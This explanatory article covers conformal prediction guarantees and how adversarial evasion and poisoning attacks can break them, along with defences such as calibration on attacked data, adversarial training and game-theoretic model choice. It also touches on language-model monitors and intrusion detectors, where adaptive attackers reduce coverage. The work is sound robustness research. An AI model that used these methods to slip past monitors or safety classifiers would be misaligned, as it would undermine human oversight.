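# Conformal prediction under adversarial attack, in stochastic systems and under policy change: what its guarantees can and cannot promise

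## What does a conformal guarantee say?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty in a model's predictions. It replaces the model's single answer, such as a label for a photograph or a temperature for tomorrow, with a set of answers (an interval, when the answer is a number). The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 90%. This guarantee holds for any model, including a large neural network that nobody can analyse directly, and for small samples as well as large ones. It also requires few assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) contrasts the method with nonparametric statistics, an older branch of statistics that also tries to avoid a fixed model of the data, but where most results still require the distribution to be smooth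 or otherwise well behaved.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the method to work that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik did between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had been a student of the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and the idea of scoring how odd a data point looks grew out of Kolmogorov's attempts to define when a finite sequence is random. The original procedure, now called full conformal prediction, retrains the model once for every candidate answer, which is impractical for most modern networks. In 2002 Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, developed split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once and is now the most widely used version. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003,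 while he, Vovk and Gammerman were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on the subject.

### Exchangeability and the nonconformity score

The guarantee rests on one assumption about the data, exchangeability. Random examples Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Informally, someone given the examples in a shuffled pile could not tell which came last. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, such as patient files picked at random from a hospital's archive.

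Exchangeable examples need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two binary values that come out as (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 3/8 each and as (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/8 each. The two values tend to differ, so knowing one helps predict the other, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Daily temperatures from March to June are not exchangeable, because later days tend to be warmer, so their order carries information.

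The other ingredient is a nonconformity score S(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the input x badly. For a classifier that outputs a probability for each label, a common choice is one minus the probability of y. For a model f that predicts a number, the usual starting point is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. The guarantee holds for almost any choice of score, but a poor choice makes the result less useful.

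### The procedure

Split conformal prediction needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples that were not used to train it. The user also chooses an error rate α, which gives a target coverage of 1 − α (the probability that the prediction set contains the true label). The steps are as follows.

1. Train the model on other data and fix the score function S.
2. Compute the score S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) of each calibration example, using its true label.
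3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return the prediction set C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ q}, that is, every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, the resulting sets satisfy

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and if no two scores tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With a thousand calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage therefore lies between 90% and about 90.1%.

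When the calibration set is so small that α is below 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n and there is no k-th smallest score to use as the threshold. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for engineers of autonomous systems, handles this by adding an infinite value to the list of calibration scores. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which makes it valid but uninformative. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 calibration examples to avoid this, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

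### Why the truth lands in the set

The proof uses the n calibration scores and the score of the new case, computed with its true label, which the user does not know. Because the score function was fixed beforehand, exchangeable examples yield exchangeable scores. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). This happens exactly when it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score. That calibration score is the threshold, and the set contains every label whose score is at or below it. The set therefore contains the true label with probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability.

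The argument makes no assumption about the accuracy of the model or the shape of the distribution. It does require that the new case be treated the same way as the calibration examples, and a user can break this condition by accident. The obvious way is to compute the scores on the training data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so those scores are too low, the threshold is too low as well, and the prediction sets miss the true value too often. A subtler mistake, which appears among the exercises of Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to choose between two models by keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The guarantee is then lost even when all the data are exchangeable, because the calibration examples have helped to choose the score function and the new case has not.

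The "+1" in the formula for k corrects for estimating the threshold from a finite sample. When n = 100 and α = 0.1, the target coverage is 90%. By the rank argument, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold gives a coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, which is slightly too low. The formula sets k = 91, which raises the coverage to 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The probability in a conformal guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*). A 90% guarantee means that if we repeatedly collected fresh calibration examples, computed the threshold and tested one new case, the prediction set would contain the truth at least 90% of the time. This average is called marginal coverage, and it does not determine how often the sets contain the truth for a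 particular kind of input or with a particular calibration set.

### An example with 99 photographs

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of animals, the calibration set has n = 99 pictures, and the target coverage is 90% (all figures in this example are invented). Then k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, and coverage is exactly 90/100 if there are no ties. Each calibration picture's score is one minus the probability that the model gives to its true label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, nine calibration pictures have a higher score, and the prediction set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

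Given a sharp photograph of a fox squirrel, the model assigns "fox squirrel" a probability of 0.94. No other label can reach the 0.15 needed for inclusion, so the set contains one label. In the next picture, a branch hides half of the animal. The model assigns 0.41 to "fox squirrel", 0.27 to "marten", 0.19 to "grey fox", 0.06 to "mongoose" and the small remainder to other species. The first three labels have scores of 0.59, 0.73 and 0.81, which are low enough for inclusion, while "mongoose" is excluded because its score is 0.94. The user sees a set of three labels, and its size indicates that the picture is hard to classify.

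This score can produce an empty set. If the model spreads its probability evenly over twenty species, for example, each gets 0.05 and no label passes. An empty set always misses the true label, and these misses count toward the 10% that the guarantee allows. A practitioner who wants to avoid empty sets can always include the top label, since adding labels never lowers coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates build a similar adjustment into another common score.

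### What a poor model costs

A bad model comes with the same guarantee as a good one because the calibration step measures how bad the model is and sets the threshold accordingly. If the classifier above often gave the true label a tiny probability, the 90th smallest score might be 0.995, and the rule would keep every label with a probability of at least 0.005. Coverage would still be 90%, but the set for a hard picture could contain dozens of species.

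In the extreme case where the score is pure random noise, Angelopoulos and Bates note that the set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, it would hold about 900 of them. An even cruder method ignores the input and returns all the labels 90% of the time and none the rest of the time, which also gives 90% coverage. Coverage alone therefore doesn't show whether a method is worth using, and any comparison has to report the size of the sets too.

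The usual word for this second quantity is efficiency. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, call one method more efficient than another when its prediction sets are smaller. The size of the sets depends on the score as much as on the model. For numerical predictions, the plain error |y − f(x)| yields the interval f(x) ± q, which has the same width everywhere, even where the outcome is easy to predict. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary with the input. Another method, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that estimates a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for the outcome. It scores each example by the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x), and produces the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the original limits were too far apart, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

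Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that scoring each label by the inverse of its true probability given the input produces the smallest sets on average among all methods whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution. For a classifier, one minus the probability puts examples in the same order as the inverse of the probability, and the procedure depends only on the order. The simple score in the animal example would therefore already be the best one if the model's probabilities were correct. In practice they are not, and the sets can be improved mainly by using better models and scores that compensate for the models' particular faults.

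### When a miss is the wrong thing to count

Coverage depends only on whether the prediction set contains the truth, so all errors count equally. This is too crude for some tasks. For example, a program that marks the tumour in a medical image outputs a region of pixels. To include every tumour pixel in 90% of images, it would have to mark far too much tissue. A doctor would more likely want to limit the share of the tumour that the program misses. Similarly, when a program lists all the objects in a photograph, leaving out one of eight is a smaller error than leaving out seven.

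Conformal risk control extends the method to such cases by replacing the probability of a miss with the expected value of a loss. The user needs an output with an adjustable setting λ, where a larger λ gives a more generous output (more pixels marked, more objects listed). The user also needs a loss that never exceeds some number B and never rises as λ grows. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The procedure picks

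λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n,

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most α. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average loss on the calibration set has to come down to 0.0991 instead of 0.1.

The proof uses the rank argument in a different dress. Imagine that the user could also see the loss on the new case, and let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average over all n + 1 examples is at most α. This setting does not depend on the order of the examples, so by exchangeability the new case has the same expected loss at λ* as any other, which is at most α. The true user cannot compute λ*. But the unseen loss is at most B, and the margin (B − α)/n is just large enough to absorb it, so λ̂ is never smaller than λ*. A larger setting never raises the loss, and the bound carries over. (A technical condition on the continuity of the loss completes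 the argument.)

Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. In the example of the 99 photographs, the formula limits the calibration miss rate to 0.1 − 0.9/99 = 9/99. Allowing nine misses puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score, as before.

Risk control has two limits. The bound applies to an average, so a 10% limit on missed tumour pixels would permit a program that finds nine tumours completely and overlooks the tenth. The method also needs a loss that shrinks steadily as the output grows, and some natural losses do not. For example, the share of marked pixels that are healthy can go up or down when the program marks more pixels. For such losses, Angelopoulos and Bates use a different procedure, Learn then Test, which checks candidate settings one by one with statistical tests.

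### The single point of failure

Both proofs assume only that the data are exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues tie the prediction set more closely to this assumption by treating the set as the result of a test. For each candidate label, the test checks whether the calibration examples, together with the new input and that label, could plausibly be exchangeable. The set keeps every label that the test does not reject. They also give a short proof of a known converse, that any method whose coverage holds for every exchangeable distribution must be a form of conformal prediction.

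An attacker who alters the input after calibration breaks this property. The calibration scores come from untouched inputs, but the new score comes from an input chosen to mislead the model, so it is no longer equally likely to hold every rank. A change of policy also breaks the property, because the recorded outcomes arose under the old decision rule and the user wants to predict outcomes under a new one. Drift over time has the same effect without anyone making a decision. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a hospital model calibrated on scans of which half come from infants, then used where infants make up 5% of patients. In all three situations the procedure still returns sets that look normal, but the 90% coverage is no longer proven. A new proof needs another assumption in place of exchangeability, such as a limit on how far the attacker can move the input, or knowledge of how much the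 probability of each kind of case has changed.

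## Which promises are missing even when the assumption holds?

Even when the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over calibration sets and patients. A 90% guarantee therefore doesn't imply that the particular predictor a hospital installs covers the truth for 90% of its patients, or that it has a 90% chance of doing so for a given patient. The hospital will probably interpret the guarantee in one of these two ways.

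### One calibration set, used many times

Users normally calibrate once and keep the threshold for thousands of cases, so the coverage they get depends on which examples happened to be in the calibration set. If too many of them were easy, the threshold is too low, and the prediction sets stay too small for as long as the predictor is in use.

This effect has an exact formula when the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, so that ties never occur. Each of the n calibration scores is higher than some share of the population's scores. Whatever the model and the data, these n shares behave like independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the threshold is the share that belongs to the k-th smallest score, so it has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

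With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90 and coverage follows Beta(90, 10). Its mean is exactly 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a true coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With n = 999, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a user gets a bad calibration set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that with 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%.

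*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that coverage measured on test data varies with the random choice of test cases as well as calibration examples. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, even if the user has done everything correctly.

The Beta formula requires independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and applies only to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score whose prediction sets miss every future case on nearly a fraction α of data sets and almost none on the rest. The score is contrived, but it satisfies the marginal guarantee.

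A user who wants a guarantee about the particular threshold they computed can ask for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, under which the predictor's coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. To get it, the user raises k until the Beta distribution puts no more than δ of its probability below 1 − α. For n = 99, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 95%. For n = 999, it is roughly the 915th score, and average coverage is 91.5%. The stronger guarantee makes the prediction sets larger, but the increase shrinks as the calibration set grows.

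*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a shortcut that needs no Beta tables, which is to run the ordinary procedure with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) in place of α. The shortcut is cruder, and for n = 999 it raises the target to 93.9%. The PAC guarantee also requires a larger minimum sample. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it needs at least 29 calibration examples, because with fewer even the largest calibration score is too low a threshold. The marginal guarantee needs only 9. Some methods for predicting the outcomes of a new policy offer this stronger kind of guarantee.

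### The medical critique

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual theory does not describe how clinics work. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, as advocates often say, but only on average, with a fresh calibration set drawn before each round of predictions. A clinic calibrates once, often on scarce data, and then treats many patients.

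Their experiment used microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, calibrated it on many separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images with a 90% coverage target, and measured the true coverage of each predictor. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced coverage below 85%. With 200, almost none did.

The Beta distribution predicts the first figure, so the experiment does not contradict the theory. With ten examples, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage falls below 85% exactly when all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the population, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Kladny and colleagues criticize the inference that ten patients are enough. They explicitly exempt PAC-type methods, including Learn then Test, but add that guarantees about a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large.

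The main defence of marginal guarantees predates the critique. Vovk concluded in 2012 that users with a small sample must either accept the marginal guarantee or give up formal validity, and that split conformal prediction automatically approaches a stronger guarantee as the sample grows. A converse result by Tibshirani and colleagues supports this view. It shows that any method with the same guarantee is a form of conformal prediction, so changing the method does not help unless the user also adds an assumption.

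The critics seem right about the guarantee a single clinic gets, but the calibration set doesn't have to be "very large" to improve it. By the Beta formula, an ordinary 90% predictor calibrated on 200 independent cases has a 95% chance of covering at least about 86% of future cases. A clinic with ten cases can do the same calculation, and the result would show that it needs more data.

### The average over inputs

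A large calibration set removes the variation in coverage that comes from which calibration points were drawn, but coverage can still differ between inputs. A predictor with 98% coverage on nine tenths of cases and 18% on the remaining tenth has an overall coverage of 90%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

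One would like coverage of at least 1 − α for every single input x. This is easy if the input takes only a few values, because the user can calibrate separately for each. For continuous inputs it is impossible in any useful sense. Suppose a method achieved it for every distribution of the data. Then for any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability,

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every label y.

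This means that every label, however absurd, must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. When the outcome is a number, the set has infinite length with at least that probability. The method can do no better than returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any input x and any label y. It alters the true distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε it produces exactly the pair (x, y). Under the altered distribution, the input x always comes with the label y, so the method must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n examples contains the altered pair with probability at most nε, so the probability of including y can be at most nε lower under the true distribution. As ε shrinks to zero, this difference vanishes, and the method must include y with probability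 at least 1 − α under the true distribution too. The theorem covers even well-behaved distributions, because a method that must meet the guarantee for every distribution cannot rule out a spike that its sample missed.

Requiring coverage only in groups that make up at least a share δ of the population does not help much. A user can meet this requirement by calibrating at αδ instead of α, because if the overall miss rate is at most αδ, any such group has a miss rate of at most α even if it contains all the misses. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this means using 99.5% intervals for everybody. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to work for all distributions and all such groups.

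*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves that an ordinary marginal guarantee implies coverage of at least 1 − α/δ on all but a share δ of inputs. At a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least four fifths of inputs therefore have coverage of 50% or more, but the bound for the worst tenth is zero.

With real predictors, coverage may vary far less between inputs than in this worst case. Colombo also derives a sharper bound that depends on the variance of coverage between inputs, and estimates this variance at 0.007 to 0.015 on four data sets with a 95% target. This corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. However, much of the measured variance may be noise, because the estimator averages hits and misses over a handful of neighbouring examples. With five to ten neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about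 0.005 to 0.01 even if coverage were exactly 95% everywhere.

### Groups fixed in advance

The practical compromise is to choose the groups that matter before calibrating and compute a separate threshold for each. If the whole data set is exchangeable, so are the examples within any fixed group, and the rank argument therefore holds there too. Groups can depend on the input (such as age band or hospital), the label, or both. The general method is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

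Because the label of a new case is unknown, grouping by label means testing each candidate label against only the calibration examples that have it. Vovk tried this on a public collection of 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the ordinary procedure missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate email and 9.1% of spam. Calibrating by label brought both figures to about 5.1%. The share of emails that received both labels, and so no useful answer, rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

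The larger drawback is the need for more data, because the relevant sample size is now that of each group. A thousand examples split evenly over 20 groups leave 50 in each, and at a 90% target, coverage within a group has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 examples. If a label has fewer than about 1/α calibration examples, the procedure has to include that label in every prediction set.

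Groups may also overlap, as when a patient is both under 25 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold in every sufficiently large group that contains the new input and using the highest one. This works well when the family of groups is simple compared with the number of calibration examples, but the impossibility result applies again if the family is rich enough to separate the data in every possible way.

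Another approach is to improve the score to make coverage more even across inputs, without a finite-sample proof of the gain. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) builds intervals from two estimates, one for noise in the outcome and one for the lack of data near the input, and tunes the balance between them. On 17 regression data sets, its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those built from either estimate alone, at the same overall coverage. Coverage at each input is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the underlying models converge to the truth.

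### Cases selected by their results

The guarantee does not promise the stated coverage within a subset of predictions that a user selects. Suppose a classifier with 90% coverage processes 1,000 photographs and gives 400 of them a set with a single label. The user accepts these 400 and sends the rest to an expert. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and all of them could fall among the 400, where coverage would then be 75%. If the allowed miss rate is α overall, it can reach α/δ in a selected share δ of cases. If the user looks only at the 5% of cases that some rule has flagged, a 90% guarantee allows all of those sets to be wrong. This matters for language model monitors because real attacks may be a very small share of the traffic.

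Whether the user can repair this depends on how the selection works. A rule such as "the model's highest probability is below 0.5" uses only the input and the trained model, so it defines a group in advance, and the user can calibrate on the calibration examples that satisfy it. The rule "the set contains one label" is different because the size of the set depends on the threshold, which depends on the calibration data. One solution is to use part of the data to set a preliminary threshold that defines the selection, and then calibrate the selected group on fresh examples.

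Tuning on the calibration set causes a similar problem, even when the user looks at every prediction. In their main experiments, Azizi and colleagues use the same data to calibrate and to choose the balance between the two estimates. They therefore also report a version that splits the data between the two tasks, which has stronger theoretical support but leaves fewer examples for each.

### Rare failures

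The minimum number of calibration examples is 1/α − 1, so a miss rate α of one in a thousand requires 999 examples, and one in a million requires 999,999. A better model gives smaller prediction sets but does not lower these minimums. If a miss rate of one in a thousand has to hold separately in each of 20 groups, each group needs its own 999 examples. Similarly, a developer who wants to miss at most one in a thousand attacks of some kind has to collect 999 examples of such attacks, however much harmless data is available.

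The guarantee is also weak at this minimum. With n = 999 and α = 0.001, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the guarantee depends on one example. Coverage follows a Beta(999, 1) distribution, and the standard deviation of the miss rate is about as large as its mean of one in a thousand. The true miss rate is above the target for about 37% of calibration sets, and more than twice the target for about 14%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most one in a thousand, the user needs 2,995 independent calibration examples, again with the largest score as the threshold.

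## What can an attacker do to a conformal predictor?

The damage an attacker can do depends on which data they can reach, how much they can change it and what they know about the model. A threat model specifies these limits, and a proof of robustness holds only for attackers who stay within them.

### Threat models

An attacker can alter a new input after calibration (an evasion attack) or alter the examples used for training or calibration (a poisoning attack). Either attack can aim to remove true labels from the prediction sets, or to add so many wrong labels that the sets become useless.

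For evasion, researchers usually confine the attacker to a ball around the clean input. An image is a list of pixel values, so two images have a distance just as two points in space do. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, let the attacker replace an image x with any image in

B_r(x) = {x̃ : ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r},

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary (Euclidean, or ℓ2) distance and r is the radius. For data made of zeros and ones, they limit the number of flipped entries instead. Other researchers use the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

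A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.125 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.002, or roughly half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 allows every value to change by eight steps, which gives an ℓ2 distance of up to about 1.7.

In most of the experiments below, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate how each pixel value affects the output. A weaker attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results. Neither attacker needs to know the threshold, although knowing it helps.

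### Removing the true label

In the animal photograph example, the model gave the partly hidden animal's true label, "fox squirrel", a probability of 0.41, well above the 0.15 needed for inclusion. To remove this label, an attacker calculates which way to move each pixel value to lower the probability, and moves them all slightly. If the image has left the ball, the attacker pulls it back to the nearest point inside, then repeats the step. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Once the probability falls below 0.15, the true label's score exceeds the threshold of 0.85 and the label drops out of the set. The threshold stays the same during the attack because it was calculated from clean pictures.

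To defeat a conformal predictor, an attacker has to push the true label out of the prediction set, which is harder than changing the classifier's top guess. If "marten" overtakes the true label, "fox squirrel", but "fox squirrel" keeps a probability of 0.3, the top guess is wrong and the prediction set still contains the true label. In practice, this added difficulty gives little protection.

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated predictors on clean images from three standard datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target. They then attacked every test image with PGD, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. Average coverage fell to 27.3% on CIFAR-10, 29.2% on CIFAR-100 and 38.0% on ImageNet.

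Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, object that these radii are unrealistically small, since research on adversarial defence commonly allows an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR. They used stronger attacks, including PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but found no loss of coverage because they attacked the calibration images in the same way as the test images. This raised the calibration scores along with the test scores, and so raised the threshold. Coverage held, but the prediction sets became much larger: with ordinarily trained models, they contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 labels, compared with averages of 1.03 and 2.39 on clean images.

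In both experiments, the attack makes the classifier almost worthless. A user who calibrates on clean data loses coverage without noticing. Calibrating on attacked data makes the failure visible, because the resulting prediction sets are plainly useless.

### Enlarging the sets

Some attackers may prefer large sets. If a hospital sends every ambiguous scan to a specialist, making all the scans ambiguous would overwhelm the specialists without causing a single miss. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose, called OPSA (Optimal Size Attack). For an image with true label y, it searches the ball for the altered image x̃ that maximizes

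Σⱼ σ((fⱼ(x̃) − f_y(x̃))/T),

where fⱼ is the model's output for label j, T is a positive constant and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sum is a smoothed count of the labels that the model ranks at least as high as the true one. The attacker therefore needs neither the threshold nor the defender's target coverage.

On CIFAR-10, with a model trained to resist attacks, the average prediction set grew from 1.51 labels on clean images to 4.02 under OPSA and 3.97 under ordinary PGD, so targeting set size directly added very little. The gap was also small on CIFAR-100, where sets averaged 32.3 labels under OPSA and 32.1 under PGD.

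Coverage stayed near 90% in these tests only because Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration images. With clean calibration images, OPSA would probably reduce coverage too, since it pushes the true label down the ranking.

### Robust coverage

A defence needs a target that does not depend on any particular attack. Prediction sets have robust coverage at radius r if

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α for every altered input X̃ in B_r(X).

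The attacker may choose X̃ with full knowledge of the model, the threshold and the true label. The condition therefore means that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true label at every point of the ball around X. As before, the probability is over the calibration set and the clean new case, not over the attacker's behaviour.

The guarantee is still marginal, and it requires the clean input to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. It allows an attacker to alter an input that arrives naturally, but not to choose which input arrives. It therefore doesn't cover someone who writes a harmful request to a language model from scratch, however large the radius.

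Certified methods prove robust coverage by bounding how far the true label's score can rise within the ball and making the sets large enough to allow for it. They get the bound either by adding random noise to the input or by analysing the network itself. The defences in the rest of this part are empirical, meaning that any guarantees they have apply only to the attacks the defender considered.

### Calibrating on attacked examples

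The simplest empirical defence is to deliberately calibrate on attacked examples, which Liu and colleagues also did. If the attack is a fixed procedure that alters each example separately, and the defender applies it to every calibration example, the altered calibration examples and the altered new case are exchangeable again. The rank argument then works without change, so coverage is at least 1 − α for that attack. The proof no longer applies if the attacker uses a different procedure or adapts the attack to the threshold, which depends on the whole calibration set.

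Coverage also changes when an attacker uses the same attack at a different strength from the one used in calibration. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrated a CIFAR-10 image classifier on examples attacked at an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255, then varied the strength at test time. With a 90% target, coverage fell from 93.0% at a strength of 2/255 to 85.2% at 14/255, and the prediction sets contained about 8 of the 10 labels. Their theory predicts this gradual decline and gives a range of strengths over which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. However, it relies on approximations for small perturbations and smooth models, and they tested it only with a single-step gradient attack.

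Their detailed results show a more serious problem. They also trained a model on images attacked at 16/255 and again calibrated at 8/255. Its coverage was 94.1% at a test strength of 14/255 but only 67.1% at 2/255, so preparing for a strong attack left the predictor exposed to a weak one. This is probably because the one-step attack uses the true label and leaves a trace of it in the image, which the model learned to rely on and which is fainter when the attack is weaker.

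An attacker who reacts to the defence can also reduce coverage. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studied language models fine-tuned to recognize attacks in computer network traffic. An intruder controls some features of the traffic, such as the number of packets they send. Calibrating on traffic with random changes to these features restored coverage against changes of the same kind. But an attacker who repeatedly queried the model's score and searched for the most damaging changes still reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

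Li defends against this attacker by computing the score only from features that the attacker cannot influence, directly or indirectly. Altering the other features does not change the score, so coverage cannot change. None of 180 attack attempts altered the protected features, but dropping the others reduced accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. The guarantee holds for changes of any size, provided that the list of what the attacker can influence is correct. Photographs usually have no features to protect in this way, because an attacker can change every pixel.

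### Adversarial training

Calibration can restore coverage only by enlarging the prediction sets, so the defender also needs a model that performs better under attack. The standard method is adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify attacked versions of its training images correctly but does not by itself guarantee coverage.

Adversarial training can reduce the size of the prediction sets. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, calibration and test images were both attacked at 8/255, and adversarially trained models produced sets that averaged 2.54 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.29 on CIFAR-100, with coverage of 93.3% and 92.0%. These sets are still much larger than those for clean images, but they exclude most labels.

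Training that improves a model's accuracy under attack can also enlarge its prediction sets. MART, a refinement of adversarial training, did both on all four image collections that Liu and colleagues tested. Accuracy depends only on how often the model ranks the true label first, while set size also depends on how far down the true label falls in the other cases. Liu and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to images whose true label ranks high but not first. On CIFAR-100 this reduced the average set from 14.29 to 11.61 labels, with coverage still above 91%.

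### Defence as a game

A defender who does not know which attack to expect can prepare for a list of possible attacks. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, start with several models, including some trained against a particular attack, and proceed as follows.

1. For each model, apply every attack on the list to the calibration images and compute the threshold that each attack requires.
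2. Give the model the highest of these thresholds.
3. Measure the average set size for every pair of model and attack on separate images, and arrange the results in a table.
4. Treat the table as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker wants large sets and the defender wants small ones, and solve it. The solution tells the defender which model to use, or with what probabilities to choose among several.

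Coverage holds because the calibration step gives a valid threshold for each attack on the list, and raising a threshold never lowers coverage. The game affects only efficiency. In the experiments, the game's solution was often to use a single model all the time. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, which Luo, Bao and colleagues published in 2026, extends the tests to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It proves that the equilibrium strategy keeps coverage valid and minimizes the worst-case set size, provided the attacker uses only attacks from a known set.

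The 2024 coverage theorem assumes that the attacker uses the same attack on every image. An attacker could instead try every listed attack on each image and keep the result that raises the true label's score most. If each of three attacks causes misses on a different 10% of images, this attacker causes misses on 30%. The defender can prevent this by calibrating on the highest score that any listed attack produces for each example. This preserves exchangeability but raises the threshold. Neither this method nor the original one accounts for attacks outside the list.

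### Corrupted calibration data

Poisoning is easier to analyse, because the calibration data affect the prediction sets only through the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. An attacker who can replace m of the n calibration scores with any values can move the threshold by at most m ranks among the clean scores. At least k + m clean scores are at or below the one of rank k + m, and the attacker can raise at most m of them, so at least k scores are still at or below that value after the attack. The poisoned threshold therefore cannot be higher than the clean score of rank k + m. By the same argument in the other direction, it cannot be lower than the clean score of rank k − m.

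Average coverage is then at least (k − m)/(n + 1). In the example of the 99 photographs, k is 90, so five corrupted examples can lower coverage from 90% to 85% at worst. With n = 999, five corrupted examples lower it by at most half a percentage point.

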